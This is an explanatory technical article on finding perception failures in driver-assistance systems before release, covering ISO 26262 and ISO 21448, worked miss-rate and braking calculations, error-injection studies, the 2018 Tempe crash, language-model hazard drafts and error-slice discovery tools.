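# Automated discovery of perception hazards before the release of safety-critical products

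## Perception failures and the duty to look for them before release

Automated discovery of perception hazards means using software, before a product goes on sale, to find the conditions in which its perception system fails in a way that could injure someone. A perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar signals into a description of the surroundings. Road vehicles are the main case. Software that interprets medical scans raises much the same problem, and aviation has long experience of showing that a system is safe before it carries passengers.

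Most such systems are built around a model that developers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, so reviewers cannot find its weaknesses by reading the code. Its errors tend to cluster in particular conditions, such as in rain, at dusk, or around a kind of clothing that was rare in the training data. Engineers have to test the model to find these clusters.

### How a detector works and how testers score it

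*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides perception in driver assistance into two layers. The lower layer picks out edges, textures and basic shapes from raw signals, and the upper layer combines them into objects and scenes. Functions such as lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking (AEB) use the results. AEB applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver does not react.

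The object detector is the most important component here. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its boxes come close to the drawn ones. In use, the model computes many candidate boxes for each image, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software merges duplicates, drops boxes that score below a threshold, and passes the rest to the braking software. A score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 are correct.

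Testers need a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule uses intersection over union, the overlap of two boxes divided by the total space they cover, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, work with lidar detections of cars and count a box as correct if they can pair it with one annotated car at a value of at least 0.5. A box on empty road, a badly placed box and a second box on the same car are all false detections. A labelled object with no correct box is a miss. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct.

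In an invented example that will recur, a manufacturer tests a camera-based pedestrian detector that feeds automatic emergency braking. The detector misses 800 of 20,000 labelled pedestrians, so its miss rate is 4% and its recall is 96%. If it also returned 1,200 boxes that match no pedestrian, its precision would be 19,200 out of 20,400, or about 94%.

Raising the detection threshold removes some false detections but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither direction is the safe one for emergency braking, because both kinds of error can injure people. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) lists two hazards for such a function: the car fails to stop before an obstacle, or it brakes hard for an object that does not exist, and the car behind may run into it.

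### What a good average can hide

A 4% miss rate can be nearly harmless or lethal, depending on whether the detector keeps missing the same person. Real misses are not independent from one image to the next. If the detector fails on a person because of what that person is wearing, it will probably keep failing until the car reaches them. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian three times in a row would be 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.04, or about 6 in 100,000. Because a camera takes many images a second, the car would then brake only a fraction of a second late.

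Such a group barely affects the average miss rate. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 pedestrians share some feature and that the detector misses 100 of them. The miss rate is then 50% for this group and 3.5% for everyone else, and fixing the weakness completely would lower the overall rate only from 4% to 3.5%. If the test set held just five such pedestrians and the detector missed all five, they would account for 0.025 percentage points of the overall rate.

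Cars on sale show the same pattern. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), a report from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025). Kidd and Spivey drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a crossing mannequin and varied its clothing and the street lighting. When the mannequin wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, two of the cars did not slow down at any level of lighting, although both had slowed for plain black clothing in at least some conditions. The strips make a walking person easier for human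 drivers to recognise, but Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline for the software. This is a guess, because the researchers observed only the cars' behaviour and ran at most three trials per condition.

In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested cars at night, and none avoided the pedestrian target. AAA repeated the test for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), and four newer cars avoided the target in 12 of 20 night runs. When the target wore a road worker's high-visibility clothing, they avoided it in 13 of 20. The Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run in five to three, but the Honda Accord, which had avoided the target in two of five runs with ordinary clothing, now hit it in all five without braking. Five runs per car in each condition are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a pooled score can rise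 while one product gets worse at avoiding the people the clothing is meant to protect.

Patel and Jung looked for the same effect inside the detector. They chose a limit on uncertainty that kept the share of wrong detections below a target in one condition, then applied that limit unchanged in another. When they counted single lidar frames, they found cases at far distance and in rain where the share exceeded the target. In rain, a standard summary measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall, so an engineer watching only that measure would have missed the problem. But frames from one drive resemble each other, and when Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of their two public data sets had enough sequences to settle the question.

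### Nothing was broken

Before its tests, AAA checked the cars for signs of malfunction and had a dealership calibrate the Accord's sensors. The car that hit the target five times was in working order by every ordinary check. Failure without a detected malfunction is the gap between the two main safety standards for vehicle electronics.

ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with malfunctions, meaning random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (how badly it could injure someone), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avert harm). Together, the three ratings determine either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements, or the label QM (quality management), where ordinary quality practice is enough. The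 scheme assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended.

That assumption can fail for functions that depend on sensing, so ISO (2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by a standards association for vehicle testing, gives damage to a camera's sensor as an example of what the standard does not cover. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes the two standards in more detail. It assigns a light detector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262, the scattering of light by airborne particles to ISO 21448, and a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside to both.

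A low rating under ISO 26262 does not exempt an event from ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a car that wrongly offers its hands-off driving feature, designed for motorways, on a road beside one. They rate the event QM under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 still requires a risk evaluation because injury is possible and the driver cannot always prevent it. Their example is hypothetical, but perception components are often rated QM, and some engineers take that rating as permission to stop looking for hazards.

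### The ideas of ISO 21448

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system, either because the specification leaves something out or because the technology performs too poorly. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates the weakness.

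ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system's poor accuracy is the performance insufficiency, and the features of the sign and road that led to the mistake are the triggering condition. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives an example of a gap in the specification, in which a car passing a row of parked vehicles cannot predict the behaviour of pedestrians hidden behind them because the specification omits hidden areas. A person standing in a hidden area is the triggering condition. A possible remedy is to require labelled hidden areas in the training data.

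A component's error becomes a hazard only through the behaviour of the whole system. In the invented example, the 800 misses are errors by the detector. A miss leads to hazardous behaviour when the car fails to brake for someone it should have braked for, and harm follows only if nobody regains control in time. Hazard analysis identifies which misses can lead to harm.

ISO 21448 places every relevant scenario in one of four areas, according to whether it leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about it:

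| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce the risk in area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use. Area 3 is harder to address because developers can't fix a weakness they haven't noticed. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its outcome is. A search that finds a thousand variants of one rare situation therefore moves a thousand scenarios out of area 3 but may change the risk very little.

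Before release, a manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 must search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7), evaluate the known hazardous scenarios (clause 10), and demonstrate with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown ones meets its acceptance criteria (clause 11). Monitoring in the field continues after release. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and legal approval, for instance under UN Regulation No. 185, is separate. Clause 11 is awkward because, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to determine how large the set of hazardous scenarios is.

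### What a machine search adds

Manufacturers have long looked for perception failures in two ways. In one, specialists list conditions that might disturb a camera, such as low sun, spray or a dirty lens, and test each one. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case* describes a first round in which engineers add one condition at a time so that they can tell which caused a failure. This is sensible, but it would have missed the Accord's complete failure, which occurred only when high-visibility clothing was combined with darkness. By day the car stopped for the clothing in all five runs, so a tester who varied only the clothing would have ruled it out as a hazard. A list of 30 conditions contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, more than a team can stage on a test track, and it omits any condition the specialists did not think of.

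The other way is to drive. Test drives can run into conditions that no expert listed, but they do so slowly. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the calculation in ISO 21448. Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate of a hazardous event per kilometre and α the accepted chance of passing a system that is in fact worse than that. The car must then cover

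distance = −ln(α) / *A*

without a single such event. For an illustrative limit of one event per 10 million kilometres and an α of 5%, the distance is about 30 million kilometres. One event on the way means that the system has failed the test, and after a modification the count starts again from zero. The formula also takes for granted that the test routes resemble the roads and weather of real use.

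Automated discovery uses software to search for perception failures before release. The software can sort a company's existing images into groups on which the detector fails, generate images of conditions missing from the data, or vary a simulated traffic situation thousands of times and keep the variants with unsafe outcomes. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 includes systematic or random variation of scenario parameters among its methods for unknown scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that writes scene layouts, runs them in a simulator and flags an area 3 scenario whenever the navigation system under test crosses a safety limit.

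Automated search can test more scenarios and more combinations of conditions, and it can find failures that no one had named. But people still choose what the program may vary, and a failure in a simulator may be a fault of the simulator. Because the search targets failures, it also doesn't measure how often they would occur in traffic, which is what the acceptance criterion is usually about. It is therefore better at moving scenarios from area 3 to area 2 than at showing that area 3 is nearly empty. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing the distance that test cars must cover, including simulated driving, and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

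Engineers first define which perception errors are dangerous, then search for the conditions that produce them and confirm that the findings are real. They then estimate what the search has missed, document the results and the reasons for trusting the search tool (tool qualification), and submit everything to an assessor or approval authority.

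## Deciding which perception errors are dangerous

The detector in the running example misses 800 of 20,000 pedestrians, but most of these misses may be harmless. Some of the 800 were on a far pavement, where the car would never have reached them, while others were a second from being hit. To separate the dangerous misses from the harmless ones, safety engineers start with the injuries a vehicle could cause, identify the behaviour that would cause them, and derive a requirement on perception that a program can check.

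### Two ways to analyse hazards

Engineers assign the severity, exposure and controllability ratings through hazard analysis and risk assessment, an ISO 26262 procedure. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). If no class is zero, engineers can reproduce the results in the lookup table given by Abbaspour and colleagues by adding the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives ASIL B, 7 gives ASIL A, and anything lower gives QM.

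Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h does not brake for a pedestrian crossing ahead. The impact can kill, so severity is S3, and cars meet crossing pedestrians on most urban trips, so exposure is E4. Controllability is debatable because it depends on the moment from which the analyst assesses it. Before the emergency, the driver is supposed to be watching and could brake, which suggests C1 and ASIL B. But emergency braking exists for the moments when the driver has not reacted, and from then on hardly anyone could prevent the impact, which suggests C3 and ASIL D.

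System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find hazards in which no part has broken. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here the death of a pedestrian, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car closing on a person too fast to stop. Next they ask how each control action could be unsafe. The software may fail to command braking when someone is in the way, command it on an empty road, command it too late, or release the brakes too soon. Finally they look for causes, such as a detector that misses the person for so long that the car brakes late. The matching constraint is that the detector must report anyone in the car's path early enough for the car to stop, but analysts still have to work out how long a miss is too long and how early a report must come.

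### Why equal errors differ in danger

Ordinary scores weight every miss equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a car 10 m ahead on a collision course.

The oldest correction is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. A related measure, time to brake, is the time left before braking must begin. Both need a threshold to separate critical objects from the rest, and both count only objects on a collision course, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. They also ignore the kind of error, so a phantom object that causes needless braking can get the same score as a missed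 person whom the vehicle then hits.

Kaul and colleagues therefore score each kind of error by the effort it demands. For a missed object they compute the braking that the car would need to avoid it, and take the highest value reached during the miss. If the object is not accelerating, the formula is

deceleration = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

where *v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the delay before the brakes act. At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a person 40 m ahead requires 2.7 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 20 m the figure is 6.1 m/s², and at 15 m it is 8.9 m/s², near the limit of a dry road. For a phantom they add up the speed that the car would lose for nothing. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds never called for more than 1.6 m/s², yet it would have cost the car about 26 km/h.

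On two public sets of driving recordings, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for concern. The weighting also changes how detectors compare. On one data set, a system that combined lidar and camera produced 3,440 phantom cars, compared with 36,239 for a lidar-only system, but it had more critical misses (919 compared with 696). Kaul and colleagues ran both systems at the same confidence threshold, which may give each a different balance between misses and phantoms, so these results do not prove that one is safer.

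Misses rated critical still need checking, because the filter that decides whether a collision is possible ignores lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars in that data set were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors to examine, not for certification. *EPSM* (2025) also weights misses by the severity of the collision they could cause.

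### How many frames a car can afford to miss

A braking calculation converts "too long" into a number of camera frames. Suppose that the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into its path 30 m ahead, and that the detector processes ten frames a second. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation framework for pedestrian and cyclist safety, assumes a deceleration of 7.72 m/s², taken from the test protocol of the European safety programme Euro NCAP, and requires the software to detect a person in three consecutive frames before it brakes. The delay is again 0.3 seconds.

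- Braking takes 13.9² / (2 × 7.72) = 12.5 m.
- The car covers another 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 m before the brakes act.
- The software must therefore decide at least 16.7 m before the pedestrian.
- The car reaches that point after (30 − 16.7) / 13.9 = 0.96 seconds.

The camera delivers ten frames in that time, counting the one at the start. The detector has to find the pedestrian in the last three, so it can miss the first seven. The same calculation for other cases gives these limits:

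| Speed | Pedestrian appears at 20 m | At 30 m | At 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 missed frames | 25 | 37 |
| 50 km/h | 0 | 7 | 14 |

On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s², the limit falls from seven missed frames to two. The order of the misses also matters. A detector that repeatedly finds the person in two frames and misses the next has a recall of 67% but never triggers the brakes. If it instead misses seven frames and then finds the person in the next three, its recall is only 30%, but the car stops.

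Many systems also have a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects between frames. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many consecutive missed detections could lead to a crash when a car with a lidar detector and a tracker approaches a stopped vehicle. From 40 km/h, the car starts to brake gently about 35 m away. The worst place to lose the stopped vehicle is 19.65 m away, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If the software then treats the road as clear, the car may accelerate, and after 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten a second, even its hardest braking, a mild 2.86 m/s², can only just prevent a crash. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash requires at least 14 consecutive misses.

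Salay and colleagues then estimated that, allowing for sampling error, the chance of 14 or more misses in one approach is at most about 1 in 10,000. Most of this figure comes from crowded scenes. The detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in those scenes (4.5% against 5.2%), but the estimate for them rests on only 67 frames, so the allowance for sampling error is larger.

The estimate assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues warn that this assumption does not hold for unusual cars, which the detector will probably miss every time. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, those cars alone would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

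Engineers can set requirements that limit how long a miss lasts. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian emergency brake, limits the miss rate to 7% within 50 m. It also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss each pedestrian within 80 m in at most one frame. The detector in the running example would meet the 7% limit on average but exceed it for the group of 200 pedestrians.

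The rate can also come from a target for the whole vehicle. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from the rate at which human drivers have severe accidents. It concludes that severe misses in highway driving must be rarer than 10⁻⁴, if misses do not depend on speed.

### Feeding false perceptions to the driving software

A formula assumes a simple response to a perception error, but the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may react in unexpected ways. In error injection, engineers feed the planner false perceptions in a simulator and count the collisions.

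In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) tested perception errors at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where an automated car had to find a gap among five crossing cars that had right of way. A program altered the crossing cars' perceived positions before the driving software received them. "Hallucination" here means any such false perception, including a missing car. The researchers tested 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each. They compared 9,661 valid runs with injection to 8,695 without it. About 1 in 100 of the runs without injection ended in a collision.

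| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Rotated positions | 2.5 |
| Phantom car | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Wrongly scaled distances | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The type of error mattered less than these averages suggest. Rotating the positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A miss or phantom involving the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, while one involving the third cut them to a quarter of the baseline. These results come from one junction and one simplified planner, and another layout could reverse them.

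Nascimento and colleagues also report that injection reduced the average smallest gap to another car from 8.62 m to 7.02 m, but this result is hard to accept. In half of the combinations, the program injected an error either for the whole run or not at all, with a probability of injection between 1% and 50%. Only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error, yet the average gap across all of them was 1.73 m smaller than the baseline. To produce that difference, the runs with errors would have had to lose about 9.5 m each on average, which is more than the entire baseline gap. If the design was as described, something besides the injected errors differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results look more reliable, since the odds of a collision did not rise at the two lowest probabilities, but comparisons between error types are safer than comparisons with the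 baseline.

### The Tempe crash: detected but not understood

An automated car can detect a person in time and still hit them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

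| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

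Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that at 2.6 seconds the car was about 50 m away and could still have stopped within the software's braking limits. By 1.2 seconds it was about 22 m away and needed to brake at more than 8 m/s², above the software's maximum of 7 m/s².

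The planner then delayed braking further. Uber had designed it to hold back the brakes for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid hard braking for false alarms. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The system reported no sensor or system failure, and a test that only counted detections would have revealed little wrong. A requirement that covers this case would have to include a stable classification and a correct predicted path. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

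### Hazard lists drafted by language models

A hazard analysis includes a case, such as a person pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk, only if someone thinks of it. Language models can quickly produce long lists of such cases, so researchers have begun to compare the models' drafts with experts' work.

The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026), concerns ratings under ISO 26262. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had analysed in industrial projects. All the cases involve unintended acceleration. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the malfunction leads to an accident was 0.2 out of 1. In one case, the experts described a downhill road and a vehicle 33 m ahead, but the model left out both details and wrote that the road was straight.

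The models' ratings were worse. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare ASIL classes the same weight as common ones. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations before resolving their disagreements. On controllability, a few simple hand-written rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

In one example, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 m ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The experts chose C1 and ASIL B because the driver has time to react, and the model chose C3 and ASIL D. That error is cautious, but many others understated the risk. Across all models, 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A to C received a QM rating, and the share rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

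Studies of other methods reached similar conclusions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found that models from different companies agreed on the substance of the losses in an STPA but listed different numbers of them. For automatic emergency braking, one model listed eight, ranging from deaths to warranty claims for worn brakes. The study also includes invented or misapplied safety standards among the hazards of its own analysis tool. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (2025), Kaya, Bovell and colleagues had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA unaided and found weaknesses in both. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models wrote for hazard studies in the process industry were valid.

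None of these figures measures how well a model lists the conditions that disturb a camera, and newer models may do better. For now, the figures support using a model to add to a list that engineers then check and rate. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), for example, the model proposes unsafe control actions and accident scenarios, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one.

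### From operating conditions to a search space

The listed conditions still have to be turned into parameters that a program can vary. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers usually define the ODD, identify triggering conditions within it, build scenarios from those conditions, and then judge each test by how the vehicle responds.

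Each attribute of the ODD becomes one dimension of the search. For the pedestrian detector, four levels of light, four kinds of weather and five speeds give 80 combinations. The hazard analysis adds dimensions that an ODD usually leaves out because it describes roads and weather more than people. Six kinds of clothing and five ways of moving, including pushing a bicycle, bring the total to 2,400 combinations. The same attributes can later describe error slices, the groups of images on which the detector fails unusually often.

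Any condition that the ODD does not exclude belongs in the search. Uber ruled out heavy rain and accumulated snow for its tests in Tempe but set no limit on lighting, so darkness was part of the ODD.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* represents the operating domain as a grid of named values instead of a continuous space, so when a run fails, the program can look up the combination of values that triggered the failure. But a grid can miss a weakness at values it doesn't include. In Nascimento and colleagues' simulation, a search that tried only the 0.29-second delay would have found nothing, although twice that delay tripled the odds of a collision.

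The braking calculation sets the pass mark for each combination. For example, when a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, the detector fails if it misses the pedestrian in all of the first eight frames.

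## Finding groups of images on which a model fails

A manufacturer usually has thousands of labelled test images before it has a complete list of conditions to search. Slice discovery uses software to find groups of these images on which the model does badly, including groups that nobody thought to list. It needs no new recordings or simulator, so it is an inexpensive first step, but it can only group failures already in the test set.

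### What counts as an error slice

Give each labelled object a loss, which for the pedestrian detector can be 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The mean loss of a group is then its miss rate. If *D* is the whole test set and *S* is a group of objects within it, *S* is an error slice when

mean loss of *S* − mean loss of *D* > τ

and when a person can describe what the members of *S* have in common. The threshold τ is for the engineer to choose. Without the need for a description the task would be trivial, because a program could put all 800 missed pedestrians into one group with a miss rate of 100%, and nobody would learn anything from it.

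In the running example, 40 of the 20,000 pedestrians are pushing bicycles at dusk, and the detector misses 5 of them. Their miss rate is 12.5%, which is 8.5 percentage points above the average of 4%. Whether this group counts as an error slice depends on τ. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, use a threshold of 0.2, or 20 points, and the detector would have to miss 10 of the 40 to exceed it. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, mostly look for error rates above 1.5 times the average, which here means 6%, so the group would qualify. For a safety case, the limit should come from the hazard analysis and not from a tool's default setting. (Five misses in 40 could also be bad luck, which needs a separate statistical check.)

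An engineer could weight each miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake as a result, instead of using a loss of 0 or 1. The tools described below use ordinary error measures, so someone still has to sort their output by danger.

### Clustering similar images

Early tools looked for clusters of errors among similar images. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar images get similar lists. The best-known example is Domino, from 2022, which Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes in three steps:

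1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, converts the test images and a collection of phrases into embeddings that the program can compare directly.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model, a statistical method for dividing points into overlapping clouds, groups the images by embedding, correct label and prediction together. This separates misses from false detections even when the pictures look alike.
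3. **Describe.** The program picks the phrases whose embeddings lie closest to each group.

To measure how much Domino overlooks, the researchers trained 1,235 classifiers on data manipulated so that each would probably fail on a known slice. The data included everyday photographs, medical images and medical time series. Domino identified only 36% of the slices, though this was the best result among the methods compared. When the researchers tried Domino on a widely used image classifier, it flagged trouble with cars photographed from the inside and with racing cars, two weaknesses that a carmaker could probably ignore.

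Clusters can also be too broad to use. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on a classifier meant to recognise people in photographs of celebrities. Domino's top slice contained 64% of all misses, and one describable feature is unlikely to explain so many.

Object detectors are harder to analyse because a detector may miss just one of six pedestrians in an image, and an embedding of the whole image hardly reflects that one person. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore joins an embedding of the detected or missed object with an embedding of an area around it twice the size. It then looks for dense clusters of misses and false detections, leaving out isolated failures. A language model and a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text) exchange questions and answers about each failure, and the language model summarises the cluster. For a car detector, *VISLIX* found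 13 slices, including failures at airports and around motorcycles.

Calculating a miss rate requires correct detections as well as errors. The five missed people with bicycles would form a cluster of errors, but the 12.5% miss rate also depends on the 35 similar people whom the detector found. VISLIX adds a correct detection to a cluster if it is closer to one of the failures than the failures typically are to each other. This rule is reasonable, but it affects the resulting miss rate.

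Descriptions are a weak point too, because they come from a model other than the one under test. VISLIX attributed a dog detector's errors to towels, pillows and furniture that the detector had mistaken for parts of dogs, but Yan and colleagues think the more likely cause was dogs that were partly hidden or only partly detected. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a separate model for descriptions. It works with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then compute the label from those predictions alone. The program finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by the predicted values of those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. The descriptions therefore refer to concepts the model used. But the method works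 only if the developers built the model this way and had labels for the concepts, so they can't simply apply it to an ordinary pedestrian detector.

### Tagging images and searching the tags

Newer tools often reverse the order. They describe every image first and then look for combinations of descriptions with many errors, so each group comes with a meaning. HiBug2 does this with GPT, OpenAI's language model, in four steps:

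1. GPT proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as pose, clutter and sharpness. It gets ideas by comparing pairs of images from the data set and from instructions to think about what makes the task hard.
2. GPT draws up a list of permitted tags for each attribute. The tool's predecessor skipped this step and produced "young", "teens" and "12" as separate ages.
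3. GPT tags every image. For 10,000 images, a run takes about half an hour with 50 parallel processes.
4. A search program counts errors for single tags, then pairs, then triples. It drops any group with fewer than ten images, along with all narrower groups inside it, because adding a tag can never make a group larger. It also removes combinations on which the model does better than on a broader group that contains them.

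For combinations of four attributes, these shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than trying every combination. However, the search can return so many slices that they are hard to manage. On 2,481 images from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, Chen and colleagues found between 2,014 and 4,808 error slices for each of four detectors, so some detectors had more slices than there were images. Most of these slices can't be separate weaknesses. In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues took a classifier that struggled with white, sitting teddy bears and trained it further on 20 images of them. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also improved slightly on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated images. A manufacturer that repairs one slice therefore has to test all the others again.

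The four detectors also tended to fail on the same slices. On average, their worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to difficulties in the task itself. If the overlap holds more widely, a second camera-based detector would be a poor backup in those conditions.

### Correcting for wrong tags

GPT generates its own attributes, but a safety assessor will want to know about the ones in the ODD. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from a fixed list of attributes that safety experts could take from the ODD. They crop each pedestrian out of the test images and use CLIP to tag the crop with the best-fitting value of each attribute. They then pass the tags and the tested model's errors to SliceLine, an existing program for searching tables of data, which ranks single attributes and pairs of attributes by error rate and group size.

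The tags are often wrong. On images taken from trains, only about 65% of the people CLIP tagged as construction workers were construction workers, and it found only about 55% of the actual construction workers. Construction workers wear high-visibility clothing, and the Accord hit people wearing such clothing in every night run.

Wrong tags usually make a weakness look milder. Suppose that only 60% of the people tagged as pushing a bicycle at dusk are really doing so, that the true miss rate for this group is 12.5%, and that it is 4% for everyone else. The tagged group will then show a miss rate of about 0.6 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 4% = 9.1%. If an engineer knows how reliable the tags are, the calculation can run backwards. Let *a* be the miss rate among tagged people and *b* the rate among the rest, *p* the share of tagged people who have the feature, and *q* the share of untagged people who lack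 it. The corrected miss rate is

(*aq* − *b*(1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

With *q* close to 1, this gives (9.1% − 1.6%) / 0.6 = 12.5%. When *p* + *q* is close to 1, the tag carries almost no information and the formula becomes unreliable, so the program discards the slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate *p* and *q* by manually checking 60 images per attribute.

They tested the correction on the celebrity photographs, which come with human-made tags. The classifier often failed on people in hats. For women in hats, the wrong tags lowered the apparent error rate to 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%, near the true 69%. For people in hats without beards, the correction raised the apparent rate from 33% to 69%, above the true 51%. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating is the safer mistake. However, it makes engineers spend time on weaknesses that are smaller than they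 look.

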